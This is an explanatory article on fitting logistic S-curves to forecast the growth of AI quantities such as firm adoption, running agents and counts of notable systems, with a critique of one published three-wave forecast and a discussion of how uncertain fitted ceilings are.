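# Forecasting the growth of AI systems with S-curves

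## What an S-curve forecast is and what it assumes

An S-curve forecast is a prediction about something that grows quickly at first, slows as it nears a limit and then stays close to it. Plotted against time, this growth looks like a stretched letter S. Forecasters have fitted S-curves to human populations, to the sales of new products and to the shares of coal and oil in the energy market, and they can apply the same method to the growth of artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known S-curve is the logistic curve, which comes from a simple model of a population living on limited resources.

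In *Genetic Re-Engineering of Corporations*, the consultant and forecaster Modis (1997) explains the model with a pair of rabbits on a fenced range. As the rabbits breed, their number doubles again and again. But the grass is limited, so as the range fills up, the rabbits compete for it and growth slows until there are about as many rabbits as the range can feed. The limited resource they compete for is their niche. The number at which growth stops is the ceiling, called the carrying capacity in ecology.

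### The equation and its solution

In symbols, the logistic equation is:

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

N is the number of members, such as rabbits, customers or machines in use, at time t. dN/dt is how fast N rises, for example in rabbits per year. K is the ceiling on N. The growth rate, r, is how fast each member adds new ones when the niche is almost empty. The bracket (1 − N/K) is the share of the niche still free. It is close to 1 while N is small, so growth is nearly exponential. It falls to zero when N reaches K, and growth stops.

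Marchetti (1991), in *The Future*, gives a physical reason for multiplying these terms together. Bacteria in a bottle of broth turn the broth into more bacteria. The speed of this process depends on both the number of bacteria and the amount of usable broth left, so it is proportional to their product.

To solve the equation, one moves everything that contains N to the left-hand side, which gives dN/N + dN/(K − N) = r dt. Integrating both sides gives ln N − ln(K − N) = r(t − t0), where t0 is a constant, and hence:

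N(t) = K / (1 + exp(−r(t − t0)))

The table tracks a population with a ceiling of 1,000 and a growth rate of 1 per year. The last column shows how large the same population would be without a ceiling.

| Years from t0 | Members (N) | Added per year | Growth per member, per year | ln(N/(K − N)) | Members without a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 18 | 18 | 0.98 | −4 | 18 |
| −3 | 47 | 45 | 0.95 | −3 | 50 |
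| −2 | 119 | 105 | 0.88 | −2 | 135 |
| −1 | 269 | 197 | 0.73 | −1 | 368 |
| 0 | 500 | 250 | 0.50 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 731 | 197 | 0.27 | 1 | 2,718 |
| 2 | 881 | 105 | 0.12 | 2 | 7,389 |
| 3 | 953 | 45 | 0.05 | 3 | 20,086 |
| 4 | 982 | 18 | 0.02 | 4 | 54,598 |

The population grows fastest at half its ceiling. Its growth rate, rN(1 − N/K), is a parabola in N that equals zero at N = 0 and at N = K, so it peaks halfway between them, at K/2, where the population gains rK/4 per unit of time. This happens at t0, the midpoint of the curve.

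Growth per member, by contrast, falls from the start. The British statistician Udny Yule drew a useful test from this in a 1925 address, which Shulman (1997) reprints in part in *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation*. If a population's percentage growth rate is steadily rising, Yule said, the population is not on a simple logistic curve. It may be passing from a slower curve to a faster one, or it may be a mixture of two populations.

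The fifth column of the table rises by the same amount every year, and forecasters make heavy use of this. The share of the ceiling that the population has reached is f = N/K. The logit of f is ln(f/(1 − f)), which, by the solution above, equals r(t − t0). Logistic growth is therefore a straight line on a graph of the logit against time, with slope r and a value of zero at the midpoint, and a forecaster can extend it with a ruler. However, the forecaster needs a value for K before computing f.

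The straight line also shows how long the growth takes. The logit is −ln 9 at 10% of the ceiling and ln 9 at 90%. The difference is 2 ln 9, or about 4.4, so the rise from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/r. With a growth rate of 0.5 per year, that is just under nine years. The rise from 1% to 99% takes about 9.2/r, roughly twice as long.

### The premises

All of this follows from four assumptions, and a forecaster who fits the curve accepts them whether or not anyone states them.

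An S-curve forecast assumes that the existing members of a population produce the new ones. This is literally true of rabbits. For products, Modis argues that each sale brings in further customers, so a product's attractiveness corresponds to the size of a rabbit's litter. A quantity does not meet this condition if it grows because someone outside adds a fixed amount each year, as when a government builds two power stations annually, even if the growth stops at some limit.

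The curve also assumes that the members draw on the same limited resource and that the ceiling stays fixed. Marchetti, an enthusiast for the method, warned that the simple logistic curve needs "great precaution" because it tacitly assumes that no competitor is in sight, that the size of the niche is constant, and that neither the species nor its surroundings change. He thought the curve was generally unfit for forecasting human populations, since people keep enlarging their niche with new technology. His warning makes it harder to justify applying the curve to a technology that is itself changing fast.

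Finally, the logistic equation assumes that growth per member falls in a straight line as the niche fills. In *The struggle for existence*, Mallet, a biologist, calls this the simplest assumption about crowding. He defends the equation as a first approximation but also lists its faults. Growth in natural populations often peaks well away from the halfway point. Many populations respond to crowding only after a delay. Some shrink when sparse because the animals cannot find mates, whereas in the equation growth per member is highest in an empty niche. Mallet says that biologists rarely observe logistic growth except, approximately, in some single-celled organisms.

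He also objects to the symbol K. The original form of the equation made growth per member equal to r − αN, where α measures how much each additional member slows the growth of the rest. The population then levels off at r/α, so the algebra is the same with K = r/α. But r/α shows that the limit depends on both multiplication and crowding, whereas K suggests a fixed number of places. If the members multiply faster and the crowding effect stays the same, the population settles at a higher level even though its range has not grown.

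### From population to technology

Thomas Malthus started the subject in 1798 by arguing that population must outrun its food supply. He assumed that an unchecked population doubles every 25 years while food production rises by a constant amount. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst wanted to know what path the population would take. In a paper of 1838 he subtracted a braking term from exponential growth, and in a longer memoir of 1845 he named the resulting curve "logistic". He wrote, in Shulman's translation, that one could make infinitely many hypotheses about how growth weakens, and that he had chosen the simplest. He lacked the data for a real test, and his work was forgotten.

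In *On the Rate of Growth of the Population of the United States*, Pearl and Reed (1920) of Johns Hopkins University rediscovered the equation without knowing of Verhulst and fitted it to the American censuses from 1790 to 1910. The fit gave a ceiling of 197 million people, a growth rate of about 0.031 per year and a midpoint in about 1914. At that rate, the rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 140 years. The last census they used had counted 92 million people, or 47% of the ceiling, so the forecast predicted a bend that the data had not yet reached.

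The original US population curve did well at first. Pearl, Reed and Kish (1940), in *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940*, compared it with three later censuses and found it 1.6% too high for 1920, 0.25% too low for 1930 and 3.7% too high for 1940. They then fitted a new curve to all the data, which gave a lower ceiling of 184 million. The population later passed both ceilings. Seattle Central College's *About United States Population, 1790-1940* gives a population of about 270 million, and it has grown since. Pearl and his colleagues had said the curve would hold only if there was "no serious or cataclysmic alteration" in the circumstances of growth. They declined to say which of their two curves would forecast 1950 better.

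In the 1920s Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra extended the logistic equation to several species by adding terms for each species' effect on the others. The Moscow biologist Georgii Gause tested the idea on yeast in the 1930s. According to Modis, Gause grew two kinds of yeast separately and each followed an S-curve; when he grew them in the same test tube, simple S-curves no longer fit either one well, but the Lotka-Volterra equations did. The plain logistic curve accounts only for competition within one population, so it can fit poorly when a rival population is present.

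Economists came to S-curves through the study of diffusion, the spread of a technology among its potential users. Griliches (1960) showed that hybrid corn spread through almost every farming area of the United States along an S-shaped path, with the fastest change near the middle. Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, modeled how a new technique spreads from firm to firm and tested the model on twelve innovations in four industries. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, studied substitution, the replacement of an older technology by a newer one that serves the same use, and found that a model with very few assumptions fitted a wide variety of cases. The practice of plotting such histories as straight lines on a logit scale comes from Fisher and Pry.

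Marchetti, at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, took the method furthest. *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model* (Marchetti and Nakicenovic, 1979) presented the logistic curve as an "invariant" of energy systems. In his best example, a forecast made after the fact, Marchetti fitted curves to the market shares of wood, coal, oil and gas between 1900 and 1920 and extended them by fifty years. The resulting share for oil in 1970 was within 2% or 3% of the real one. The result for gas was poor; gas had only just entered the market in 1920. He also fitted curves to cathedrals, airlines, Lotka's publications and the number of mainframe computers in Japan, which he forecast would approach a ceiling of about 140,000 around 1995. He said that none of his forecasts had failed in ten years. But a longer-range forecast, that the next primary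 energy source, presumably fusion, would have 1% of the energy market around 2025, did fail, because fusion plants were still not selling energy by then.

### "Natural growth in competition"

Modis (2007), who estimated that he had made between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic fits, describes logistic growth in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* as "natural growth in competition". By this he means that a well-defined "species" can multiply and that its members compete for a limited resource. In his view, a forecaster can use the curve only when these conditions hold and the species stays the same throughout. He thinks the Soviet Union suits an S-curve better than the United States does, because its mix of peoples changed little while immigration kept changing the American population.

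He also allows inferring that growth is logistic if the data already fit a large section of an S-curve. That is reasonable for a process in its later stages, but it helps little in forecasting from the early part of the curve, where there is no large section to fit.

Modis bases the method's forecasting power on the claim that no niche in nature stays partly filled "under natural circumstances", by which he means all the types of event that occurred during the period covered by the data. If competitors launched powerful new products several times in that period, another launch is natural and the forecast should still hold. A nuclear war would be a valid reason to doubt the forecast. This is a more careful form of Pearl's condition, but it has the same weakness, because after a forecast fails, the forecaster can usually find something that had never happened before. The condition constrains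 the forecaster only if the disqualifying events are named in advance.

### The quantities that people forecast in AI

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. It comes from chips, which cost money and use electricity, so the supply at any given time is limited. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Many copies of one agent can run at once, and each uses compute.

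A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems, often by the percentage of tasks solved. A time horizon measures a system's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

These quantities meet the premises to very different degrees. Copies of an agent that share a stock of compute come closest, provided that the copies already running lead to more copies, for instance by earning the money that pays for them. A percentage score has a ceiling at 100%, but one correct answer does not produce another. A time horizon has no members that multiply, and its definition sets no maximum.

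### Does AI have to follow the curve?

A common argument for using S-curves to forecast AI growth is that chips, power and customers are all finite, so exponential growth must eventually level off. Critics agree, but argue that this doesn't help with forecasting because it doesn't indicate when growth will start to slow.

Yule had already made the second point against Malthus. He said that an argument that unlimited growth leads to absurdity "tells us very little", because it shows only that the population does not increase exponentially for ever and leaves the true form of its growth unknown. A finite world is compatible with a logistic curve, but also with a lopsided curve, a series of steps, or a rise and a collapse.

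Early data also make it hard to tell a logistic curve from an exponential one. On a logistic curve, the shortfall from exponential growth equals the share of the ceiling already reached. In the table, the population at 47 members has used about 5% of its niche and is about 5% below the exponential path. If measurements are only accurate to within 10%, the bend stays invisible until at least a tenth of the niche is full. In practice it stays invisible for longer, because a forecaster who does not know the true growth rate can hide much of the shortfall by fitting a slightly lower one.

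A rough estimate of the ceiling can still give a usable date for the midpoint, even while it leaves the final level almost entirely open, so the sceptics can overstate their case. Suppose that the early growth is known and only the ceiling is in doubt. Multiplying the ceiling by ten then delays the midpoint by ln(10)/r, or about 2.3/r. For a quantity that initially doubles every year, the delay is 3.3 years, and even a thousandfold error in the ceiling moves the midpoint by only about ten years. But the estimate has to be a number with a reason behind it, and the ceiling has to stay fixed while the growth continues. The general claim that nothing grows for ever doesn't meet either requirement.

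## Choosing what to count

Suppose a country has 1,000 accounting firms and more of them start using AI every year. A forecaster who counts the firms using AI will see growth slow as the number nears 1,000. But a firm may start with one AI agent and later run fifty, so a forecaster who counts agents may see no slowdown over the same years. A logistic curve may therefore fit the number of firms but give a misleading forecast of the number of agents.

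What the ceiling K means also depends on the quantity chosen. For the firms, K is a number that anyone can look up, but for a quantity without a niche it is only the height at which a fitted curve flattens.

### Three tests

A forecaster can check a quantity against the premises of the logistic equation before fitting anything to it.

*Does the existing stock cause new growth?* One way to test this is to imagine half the stock vanishing overnight. In a nearly empty niche, logistic growth would drop by about half, because half as many members would be left to produce new ones. If half the firms using AI stopped, other firms would have fewer examples to copy, and adoption would probably slow. But if a laboratory lost half its records of solved benchmark tasks, its next model would score just as well.

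The things being counted have to use up a shared resource, so that each one leaves less for the rest, as an AI agent does by occupying chips. Growth can slow for other reasons, such as investors losing interest, and still follow an S-curve. But then no resource sets the ceiling, so the forecaster cannot estimate the ceiling by measuring a resource.

The forecaster should count something whose limit they can estimate in advance from a source other than the growth data, such as a business register or a count of chips. Otherwise they have to wait until growth slows to estimate the limit.

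| Quantity | Does the existing stock cause new growth? | What do the members use up? | Can the forecaster name the limit in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms or people using AI | Yes, in part: users set an example, but advertising also recruits | Potential users who have not yet started | Yes: the number of firms or people, less those who will never want it |
| One product's market share | Yes, in part: customers recommend it and pay for improvements | Customers of rival products | Only loosely: 100% is the maximum, but rivals usually keep some of the market |
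| Running AI agents | Yes, if their work pays for more agents | Compute | Yes, for a given date: available compute divided by compute per agent |
| Installed compute | Yes, in part: existing machines earn money for new ones, but investors also pay | Electric power, chip production and capital | Roughly, from plans for power and chip supply |
| Benchmark scores | No | Nothing | Yes: 100%, by definition |
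| Time horizons | No | Nothing | No |

Users, market share, running agents and installed compute all resemble populations, because their members can lead to more members and draw on something finite. None of them is a perfect match. Investors can fund new data centres long before the existing ones make a profit, so installed compute can grow faster than its earnings would allow. The limits on agents and compute also move as companies build more chip factories and power stations, so a forecaster has to state the date to which each limit applies.

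Benchmark scores and time horizons measure what a system can do. A score can follow an S-curve without any competition, for instance if AI systems improve steadily and most of the tasks are of medium difficulty. A time horizon could rise quickly and then flatten if research became harder. A forecaster can describe either one with a logistic curve, but r is then not a rate of reproduction, and the curve does not level off because a niche has filled.

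### Current stock or running total

The forecaster must also decide whether to count what exists now or everything that has ever existed. Modis says this question often causes confusion and has no universal answer. He would fit cumulative sales for a new product, because the market eventually fills up, but the current number for the internet or the population of the Earth.

Microsoft was a harder case. Modis argued that the forecaster should fit the company's cumulative revenue since its foundation if it was a passing phenomenon, and its revenue in each period if it was here to stay. The two fits gave dramatically different forecasts. An S-curve fitted to a running total always predicts that additions will peak at the midpoint and then shrink towards zero, so the cumulative fit implied that Microsoft's revenue would eventually decline. Modis favoured that fit in 2007 and thought that the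 company's niche might be half full, but he allowed for an exception if Microsoft changed so much that it became, in effect, a different species. Its annual revenue has since grown to several times its 2007 level.

For AI agents, the number running now is a better count than the number ever launched. An agent stops using chips when it finishes its work, so the number ever launched can keep rising indefinitely on a fixed stock of compute.

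### Does a good fit prove anything?

Modis once suggested to Marchetti that anything that grows will fit a logistic curve. Marchetti agreed and went further, saying, "Anything that begins and ends an existence will fit a logistic." Modis took this as a playful provocation. He replied in his article that even a straight line fits an S-curve if you ignore the curve's two ends, and that a fit alone does not show that a natural law is at work.

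Besides a good fit, Modis wants to see the multiplying species and the limited niche that his definition of logistic growth requires. But he also accepts a good fit over a large section of the curve as enough on its own, reasoning that whatever looks like logistic growth must be logistic growth. This weakens his answer to Marchetti. If everything with a beginning and an end fits a logistic curve, we should expect a good fit whether or not anything is competing. Modis seems to see the difficulty, because he adds that a forecaster will gain confidence from also identifying the species and its resource.

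### A history of AI as a sum of logistic curves

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, applied logistic curves to the whole history of AI to find out whether it was heading for a "technological singularity", a point at which superintelligent AI drives its own development ever faster. They concluded that this was unlikely in the foreseeable future.

Jin and colleagues' main data were 60 values, from 1950 to 2023, of the cumulative number of notable AI systems. These came from the website Our World in Data, which uses records kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. Our World in Data's *Share of notable AI systems by researcher affiliation* (2024) explains that the site adds each year's new systems to the previous total. Jin and colleagues fitted S-curves to the overall total and to three parts of it: systems from universities, from companies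 and from collaborations between them.

Since a single logistic curve cannot level off and then rise again, they added several together:

L(t) = a₀ + Σ aᵢ / (1 + exp(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

Each term in the sum is one wave of AI development. Wave i has ceiling aᵢ and midpoint mᵢ, and wᵢ is the inverse of its growth rate. The starting level is a₀. The model for the overall total has three waves, to match the usual history of AI as three booms separated by two slumps. The fit gave a wave of 15 systems centred on 1957, one of 63 centred on 1993, and one of 1,665 centred on mid-2024. The last, the deep learning wave, would be almost complete between 2035 and 2040 unless a fundamental innovation started another. By 2040 there would be about twice as many famous systems as in 2023.

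They compared this curve with four others. The results for the overall total were:

| Model | R-squared | Average percentage error | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three logistic curves | 0.9996 | 3% | 168.6 |
| Log-periodic power law | 0.9995 | 15% | 168.9 |
| One logistic curve | 0.985 | 50% | 371.1 |
| Exponential | 0.945 | 35% | 443.7 |
| Polynomial | 0.923 | 122% | 467.9 |

R-squared is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, where 1 is a perfect fit. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds a penalty of two points for each free parameter to a measure of the curve's errors, and a lower score is better.

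#### Why the fit is so good

All five curves have an R-squared above 0.92, including a polynomial whose average error is more than 100%. The values are this high because the curves are fitted to running totals. A running total never falls, so most of its variation is the climb from a low number to a high one, which almost any smooth rising curve will account for.

A line can fit a running total much better than it fits the yearly numbers, even though both contain the same information. Suppose researchers produce 10 notable systems one year and 30 the next, and keep alternating for twenty years. A straight line fitted to the yearly numbers has an R-squared below 0.01, while one fitted to the running total has an R-squared of 0.998.

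The extra waves also improve the fit, because each one adds three free parameters. The three-wave curve has nine, while a single logistic curve has three. The AIC penalises the extra parameters, but it still drops by more than 200 points. Jin and colleagues also took the number of waves from the history of AI rather than adding waves until the curve fitted. So the three-wave curve summarises the past better than a single logistic curve does. But the AIC as they use it treats the error in each year as independent, and errors in a running total are not, because a system missed in 1990 lowers every later value.

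The comparison with exponential growth is weaker than it looks. Jin and colleagues say their results strongly refute the view that AI will keep growing exponentially, but their published AIC and error figures imply that their exponential model had only one parameter. An exponential curve normally needs two, a starting level and a growth rate, so they could not have fitted both to the data.

The log-periodic power law comes a close second, which matters more for forecasting. Researchers mostly use this formula for financial bubbles, and in its usual form growth accelerates, with oscillations, towards a critical date. The sum of logistic curves beats it easily on university systems and by about five or six AIC points on company systems and collaborations. On the overall total, the two are practically tied, although the logistic curves lead to a plateau and the power law leads to runaway growth.

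#### What the forecast rests on

The two older waves contribute less than 5% of the combined ceiling, so the forecast is effectively a single logistic curve for the deep learning wave. The data end in 2023, when that wave had reached about 42% of its fitted ceiling. Pearl and Reed were in a similar position when they forecast the American population in 1920. Modis warns that fitting programs tend to make the curve flatten as early and as low as possible, which would lower the ceiling and make the midpoint earlier.

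Any logistic curve fitted to a running total also predicts an eventual decline in new systems, although the data influence its date. Jin and colleagues therefore treated deep learning as a passing phenomenon before they had evidence that it was. On their fitted curve, the number of new famous systems peaks at about 96 a year in 2024 and falls to about 10 a year by 2040.

The count does poorly on the three tests. It arguably passes the first, because earlier systems inspire later ones. But a famous system does not obviously use up anything another one needs, and the ceiling of 1,665 came from fitting the curve.

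It is also hard to define which AI systems to count. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model can qualify as notable by having over 5,000 citations, improving on the state of the art or seeming equally notable to Epoch's staff, among other criteria. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* and main data page put the citation threshold at 1,000. Recent systems have had less time to collect citations, and less prominent ones can take months to enter the database, so the newest part of the count may level off for reasons unrelated to any limit on growth. Coverage before 2010 is sparse and relies on textbooks and reviews, which makes the earlier waves of growth doubtful too. The mix of developers is also changing. According to AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), industry's share of notable models rose from 60% in 2023 to nearly 90% in 2024.

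#### Later counts

The fitted curve reaches about 1,060 famous systems by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *Records*, from later in 2026 than the June edition of its inclusion rules, marks 1,128 models as notable. That is close to the curve's figure, but steady growth of 13% a year, the curve's rate in 2023, would have given about 1,110. Epoch also adds older models as it finds them, so the comparison cannot show which curve is more accurate.

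Research papers provide a harder test. As a cross-check, Jin and colleagues fitted single logistic curves to the cumulative number of AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work. For language processing, the field behind chatbots, the fitted midpoint was early 2022, and the curve implies that yearly additions fell from about 3,900 in 2022 to 3,100 in 2025. But the site's monthly listings for this field grew from 1,397 entries in *Authors and titles for October 2022* (2022) to 2,666 in *Authors and titles for October 2025* (2025). The listings evidently count more broadly than Jin and colleagues did, so the levels are not comparable, but the curve wrongly shows a decline.

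For AI papers as a whole, the fitted curve has yearly additions rising by 88% from 2019 to 2022 and by only 32% from 2022 to 2025. Growth in computer science as a whole sped up instead. The site received 3,219 new computer science articles in January 2019 (*Article statistics for 2019*), 4,635 in January 2022 (*Article statistics for 2022*) and 8,432 in January 2025 (*Article statistics for 2025*), increases of 44% and then 82%. Computer science is broader than AI, so this is weaker evidence than the language-processing figures.

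#### What Jin and colleagues could answer

The forecasters could point out that their forecast was conditional. They expect a fourth wave to emerge as the third nears exhaustion, and growth beyond the ceiling might be a sign of it. But if every overshoot is treated as a new wave, no future count can disprove the model. They also wrote that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are an extension of deep learning and not a new wave, so it is difficult to attribute the recent growth in language papers to a fourth wave.

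The midpoint for all AI papers is late 2024, within half a year of the midpoint for famous systems. This agreement between the two main datasets would be more persuasive if they ended in different years. Both end in 2023, and a bias towards early flattening would tend to put each midpoint soon after the last data point. The researchers plan to refit the model every year, which should improve its short-term accuracy but will also move the ceiling they are trying to test.

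Their best answer is that AI development does depend on limited resources. They fitted one logistic curve to the number of internet users, who supply training data, and another to the average number of transistors in new graphics processors, which supply computing power. Both curves approach saturation after 2035. These are at least resources that could run out, but the number of transistors in a chip does not determine how many chips companies will buy, and neither resource appears in the equation that produced the ceiling of 1,665 systems.

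## Fitting one curve and stating how uncertain its ceiling is

Fitting a logistic curve means estimating its ceiling K, growth rate r and midpoint t0. Early measurements usually give a good estimate of the growth rate and a poor one of the ceiling. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) attributes this to the form of the logistic equation. While the measured quantity N is far below K, the factor (1 − N/K) is close to 1 for any large K, so the measurements contain very little information about K. After the midpoint, new measurements improve the estimate of the ceiling but add little information about the growth rate.

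### Cleaning the series

Every point in the series has to measure the same thing. If the definition changes, the forecaster should treat the data before and after the change as two series. The forecaster may also need to drop the newest points if the source is still adding late reports to them. When Modis returned to his curve of American AIDS victims after ten years, he found that some of the figures he had used differed from the current ones by up to 80%.

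Company announcements need particular care. OpenAI, for example, has usually reported ChatGPT's weekly users in round hundreds of millions. If a company rounds its users to 400 million, to the nearest hundred million, the true number could be from 350 to 450 million, an error of up to 12.5% either way. Companies also often announce user numbers when they reach a milestone, so when growth slows, data become scarcer just when the curve may be bending.

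A point far from the trend should normally stay in the fit. Modis argues that the relevant error is the point's deviation from the underlying growth pattern, not a mistake in counting. An accurate count can therefore still be a very uncertain measurement of the trend, as with the zeros for the years during the Second World War when the Nobel committees awarded no prizes.

### Absolute or logarithmic errors

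Fitting means choosing the curve closest to the data, and the forecaster has to decide how to measure the distance. With absolute errors, a miss of 50 units counts the same whether the true value is 100 or 10,000, so the largest values, usually the latest, dominate the fit. With logarithmic errors, a miss of 10% counts the same everywhere, so the small early values have as much influence as the large recent ones.

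The choice between absolute and logarithmic errors should depend on the kind of error in the data. A survey that estimates the share of firms using AI has a sampling error measured in percentage points, which suits absolute errors. An estimate of the number of installed chips is more likely to be off by some percentage of the total, which suits logarithmic errors.

If the forecaster knows roughly how uncertain each point is, the usual measure of the total miss is chi-square:

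χ² = Σ ((Dᵢ − N(tᵢ)) / σᵢ)²

Here Dᵢ is the measurement at time tᵢ, N(tᵢ) is the curve's height at that time, and σᵢ is the measurement's uncertainty. More precise measurements get more weight. Modis considers this the best technique, but admits that one can only roughly guess σᵢ for sales or revenues.

### Estimating K, r and t0

A computer program starts with arbitrary values for the curve's three parameters and adjusts them until the total error between the curve and the data is as small as possible. Kucharavy and De Guio describe this procedure in *Logistic Substitution Model and Technological Forecasting*, along with an alternative in which an expert supplies the ceiling and the program fits only the other two parameters.

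Trying many ceilings in turn is more informative. For each candidate K, the forecaster finds the r and t0 that give the lowest chi-square and records that chi-square. The best ceiling is the one with the lowest recorded chi-square, and every ceiling within 2.7 of that minimum belongs in an approximate 90% confidence range. If chi-square stays low however large K becomes, the data put no upper limit on the ceiling, and the forecaster should report this instead of the program's single best value.

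Drawing a straight line through the logits by eye gives reasonable starting values for r and t0, but an unweighted fit to the logits can give misleading estimates. An error of one percentage point changes the logit by about 0.5 when the share is 2% and by only 0.04 when it is 50%, so the early points need much less weight.

The forecaster can check the range by simulation. They treat the best curve as true, generate an artificial series from it with random errors of the right size, fit a new curve to that series, and repeat this a few thousand times. The middle 90% of the resulting ceilings gives the range. This test covers only random, independent errors. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* points out that such errors average out with enough measurements. An error that affects every round of a survey in the same way does not average out. The simulation also assumes that the true curve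 is logistic.

### When does the bend become visible?

A logistic curve falls short of its own early exponential by exactly the share of the ceiling it has reached. To derive this, one divides the curve by that exponential, E(t) = K exp(r(t − t0)):

N/E = 1 / (1 + exp(r(t − t0))) = 1 − N/K

With measurement errors of 10%, the bend therefore can't be detected until the curve reaches about a tenth of its ceiling. If measurements are accurate only to within a factor of two, it can't be detected until about half the ceiling, when growth is already at its fastest.

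These thresholds are optimistic, because the forecaster also has to estimate the early growth rate. Suppose error-free measurements run from 1% to 20% of the ceiling. At the last measurement, the S-curve is 20% below the exponential it followed at the start, but an exponential with a growth rate about 6% lower stays within about 5% of every point. Even if the measurements continue to half the ceiling, the best-fitting exponential stays within 20% of every point.

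If growth is not logistic, even perfect data may not be enough to identify the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves in which growth is purely exponential up to half the ceiling and slows only afterwards. Below that level, curves with different ceilings are identical, so no number of measurements can tell them apart. Assuming a logistic curve removes this ambiguity mathematically, but gives the forecaster "spurious certainty".

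### Debecker and Modis's simulations

The standard reference on the size of the error is Debecker and Modis (1994), *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. They generated artificial data from known logistic curves, added random errors and fitted new curves by minimising chi-square, about 35,000 times in all, so that they could compare each fitted ceiling with the true one. According to extracts from Modis's 1992 book in *S-curves (Theodore Modis)* (2021), they varied the number of data points, the size of the errors and how much of the curve the data covered.

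They turned the results into look-up tables and a rule of thumb. If the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the ceiling will be within 20% of the estimate with 90% confidence. Modis later put the confidence level at 95%, but the original abstract gives 90%.

The fit is much less certain when the data cover less of the curve. Debecker and Modis (2020), in *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19*, reproduce a graph from the original study for data covering only the first 20%. In that case, a fit with a 10% lower growth rate could have a ceiling up to twice as high. They also use the simulations to estimate the errors for epidemic curves fitted up to the peak in daily cases, which is halfway up the curve. The error is 20% for the ceiling but only 5% for the growth rate, and one day for the midpoint.

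The 2020 paper treats the link between slow growth and a high ceiling as support for the idea that slowing an epidemic increases the final number of infections. But the simulations show only that errors in the two estimates offset each other when someone fits a curve to incomplete data, not that slower growth causes a higher ceiling.

The number of measurements matters as well. Suppose a forecaster has 20 evenly spaced measurements, starting at 1% of the ceiling, with independent errors of a given percentage. A standard linear approximation gives these errors in the fitted ceiling, each equal to one standard deviation:

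| Share of the ceiling reached | Error in ceiling if each point is 5% uncertain | Error in ceiling if each point is 10% uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47% | 94% |
| 50% | 12% | 24% |
| 80% | 5% | 10% |

Multiplying these figures by about 1.6 gives the margin of error at 90% confidence. For data that reach half the ceiling with 10% errors, that margin is nearly 40%, twice the rule of thumb. Reducing it to 20% takes roughly 90 measurements, far more than many AI series contain. In the top right-hand cell, the error is so large that the data cannot rule out growth without a ceiling.

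The rule is also circular, because the forecaster has to know the ceiling to tell whether the data cover half of the curve, and the ceiling is what the fit is supposed to find. Sandberg and colleagues make the same objection to a rule that forecasts become reliable once a series reaches a third of its ceiling. They add that early estimates of the ceiling tend to drift towards twice the current level, which makes almost any growing series look half complete. They advise treating an estimate made before the midpoint as a lower bound, at least when growth per member falls steadily or increasingly fast as the niche fills.

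Modis agrees that fitted ceilings tend to be too low. To compensate, he fits the curve several times with different weights and keeps the highest ceiling, which usually comes from weighting the recent points heavily. He did this for the number of American Nobel laureates, and his forecast was still 18% too low ten years later. He correctly replied to critics that the miss was smaller than the expected error, but his adjustment had not removed the bias in this case.

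Outside knowledge can help more than a better fitting method. Sandberg and colleagues simulated 500 sets of five noisy measurements from a curve with a ceiling of 1, all taken before the midpoint. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when it was known. These results look somewhat better than they should, because Sandberg and colleagues assumed at the start that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, and the average of that range is the correct answer, 1.

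### The share of American firms using AI

In its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the U.S. Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of firms every two weeks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper from the Bureau, puts the share of firms using AI at 18% for November 2025 to January 2026. By the end of July 2026, the share in the survey was about 22%.

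Two measurements cannot determine the three parameters of a logistic curve. A curve with any ceiling above 22% can pass through both. The table places the first measurement at the end of November and compares ceilings of 25%, 40% and 100%.

| Assumed ceiling | Growth rate (per year) | Midpoint | Early May 2026 | July 2027 | July 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.57 | April 2025 | 20.8% | 24.3% | 24.9% |
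| 40% | 0.60 | March 2026 | 20.5% | 27.6% | 32.1% |
| 100% | 0.38 | December 2029 | 20.5% | 29.1% | 37.4% |

Adoption has almost finished growing on the first curve, while its fastest growth is still more than three years away on the last. But the forecasts for July 2027 under the 40% and 100% ceilings differ by only 1.5 percentage points, so a forecaster who needs a figure for the next year can largely ignore the choice between those two ceilings.

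Errors in the data affect the forecast about as much as the ceiling does. If the true share in July 2026 was 21% instead of 22%, the curve with a 100% ceiling reaches 32% in July 2028. If it was 23%, the curve reaches 43%.

#### Which ceilings survive?

The curves can first be tested against a survey round between the two measurements. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2026) gives 19.8% for the round ending on 3 May. All three curves are slightly too high for that round, by 1.0 percentage point for the lowest ceiling and 0.7 for the other two. The share also rose faster after May than before, whereas a 25% ceiling implies that growth should have slowed. This is slight evidence against a 25% ceiling, but the three curves are less than half a point apart in May, so a small sampling error could explain the difference.

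Later rounds will be a better test. If use follows either of the higher curves, it will pass 25% in the first half of 2027, and a few consecutive readings of 27% or so would rule out the lowest ceiling. Distinguishing a 40% ceiling from a 100% ceiling will probably take until 2028, when those two curves are about five points apart.

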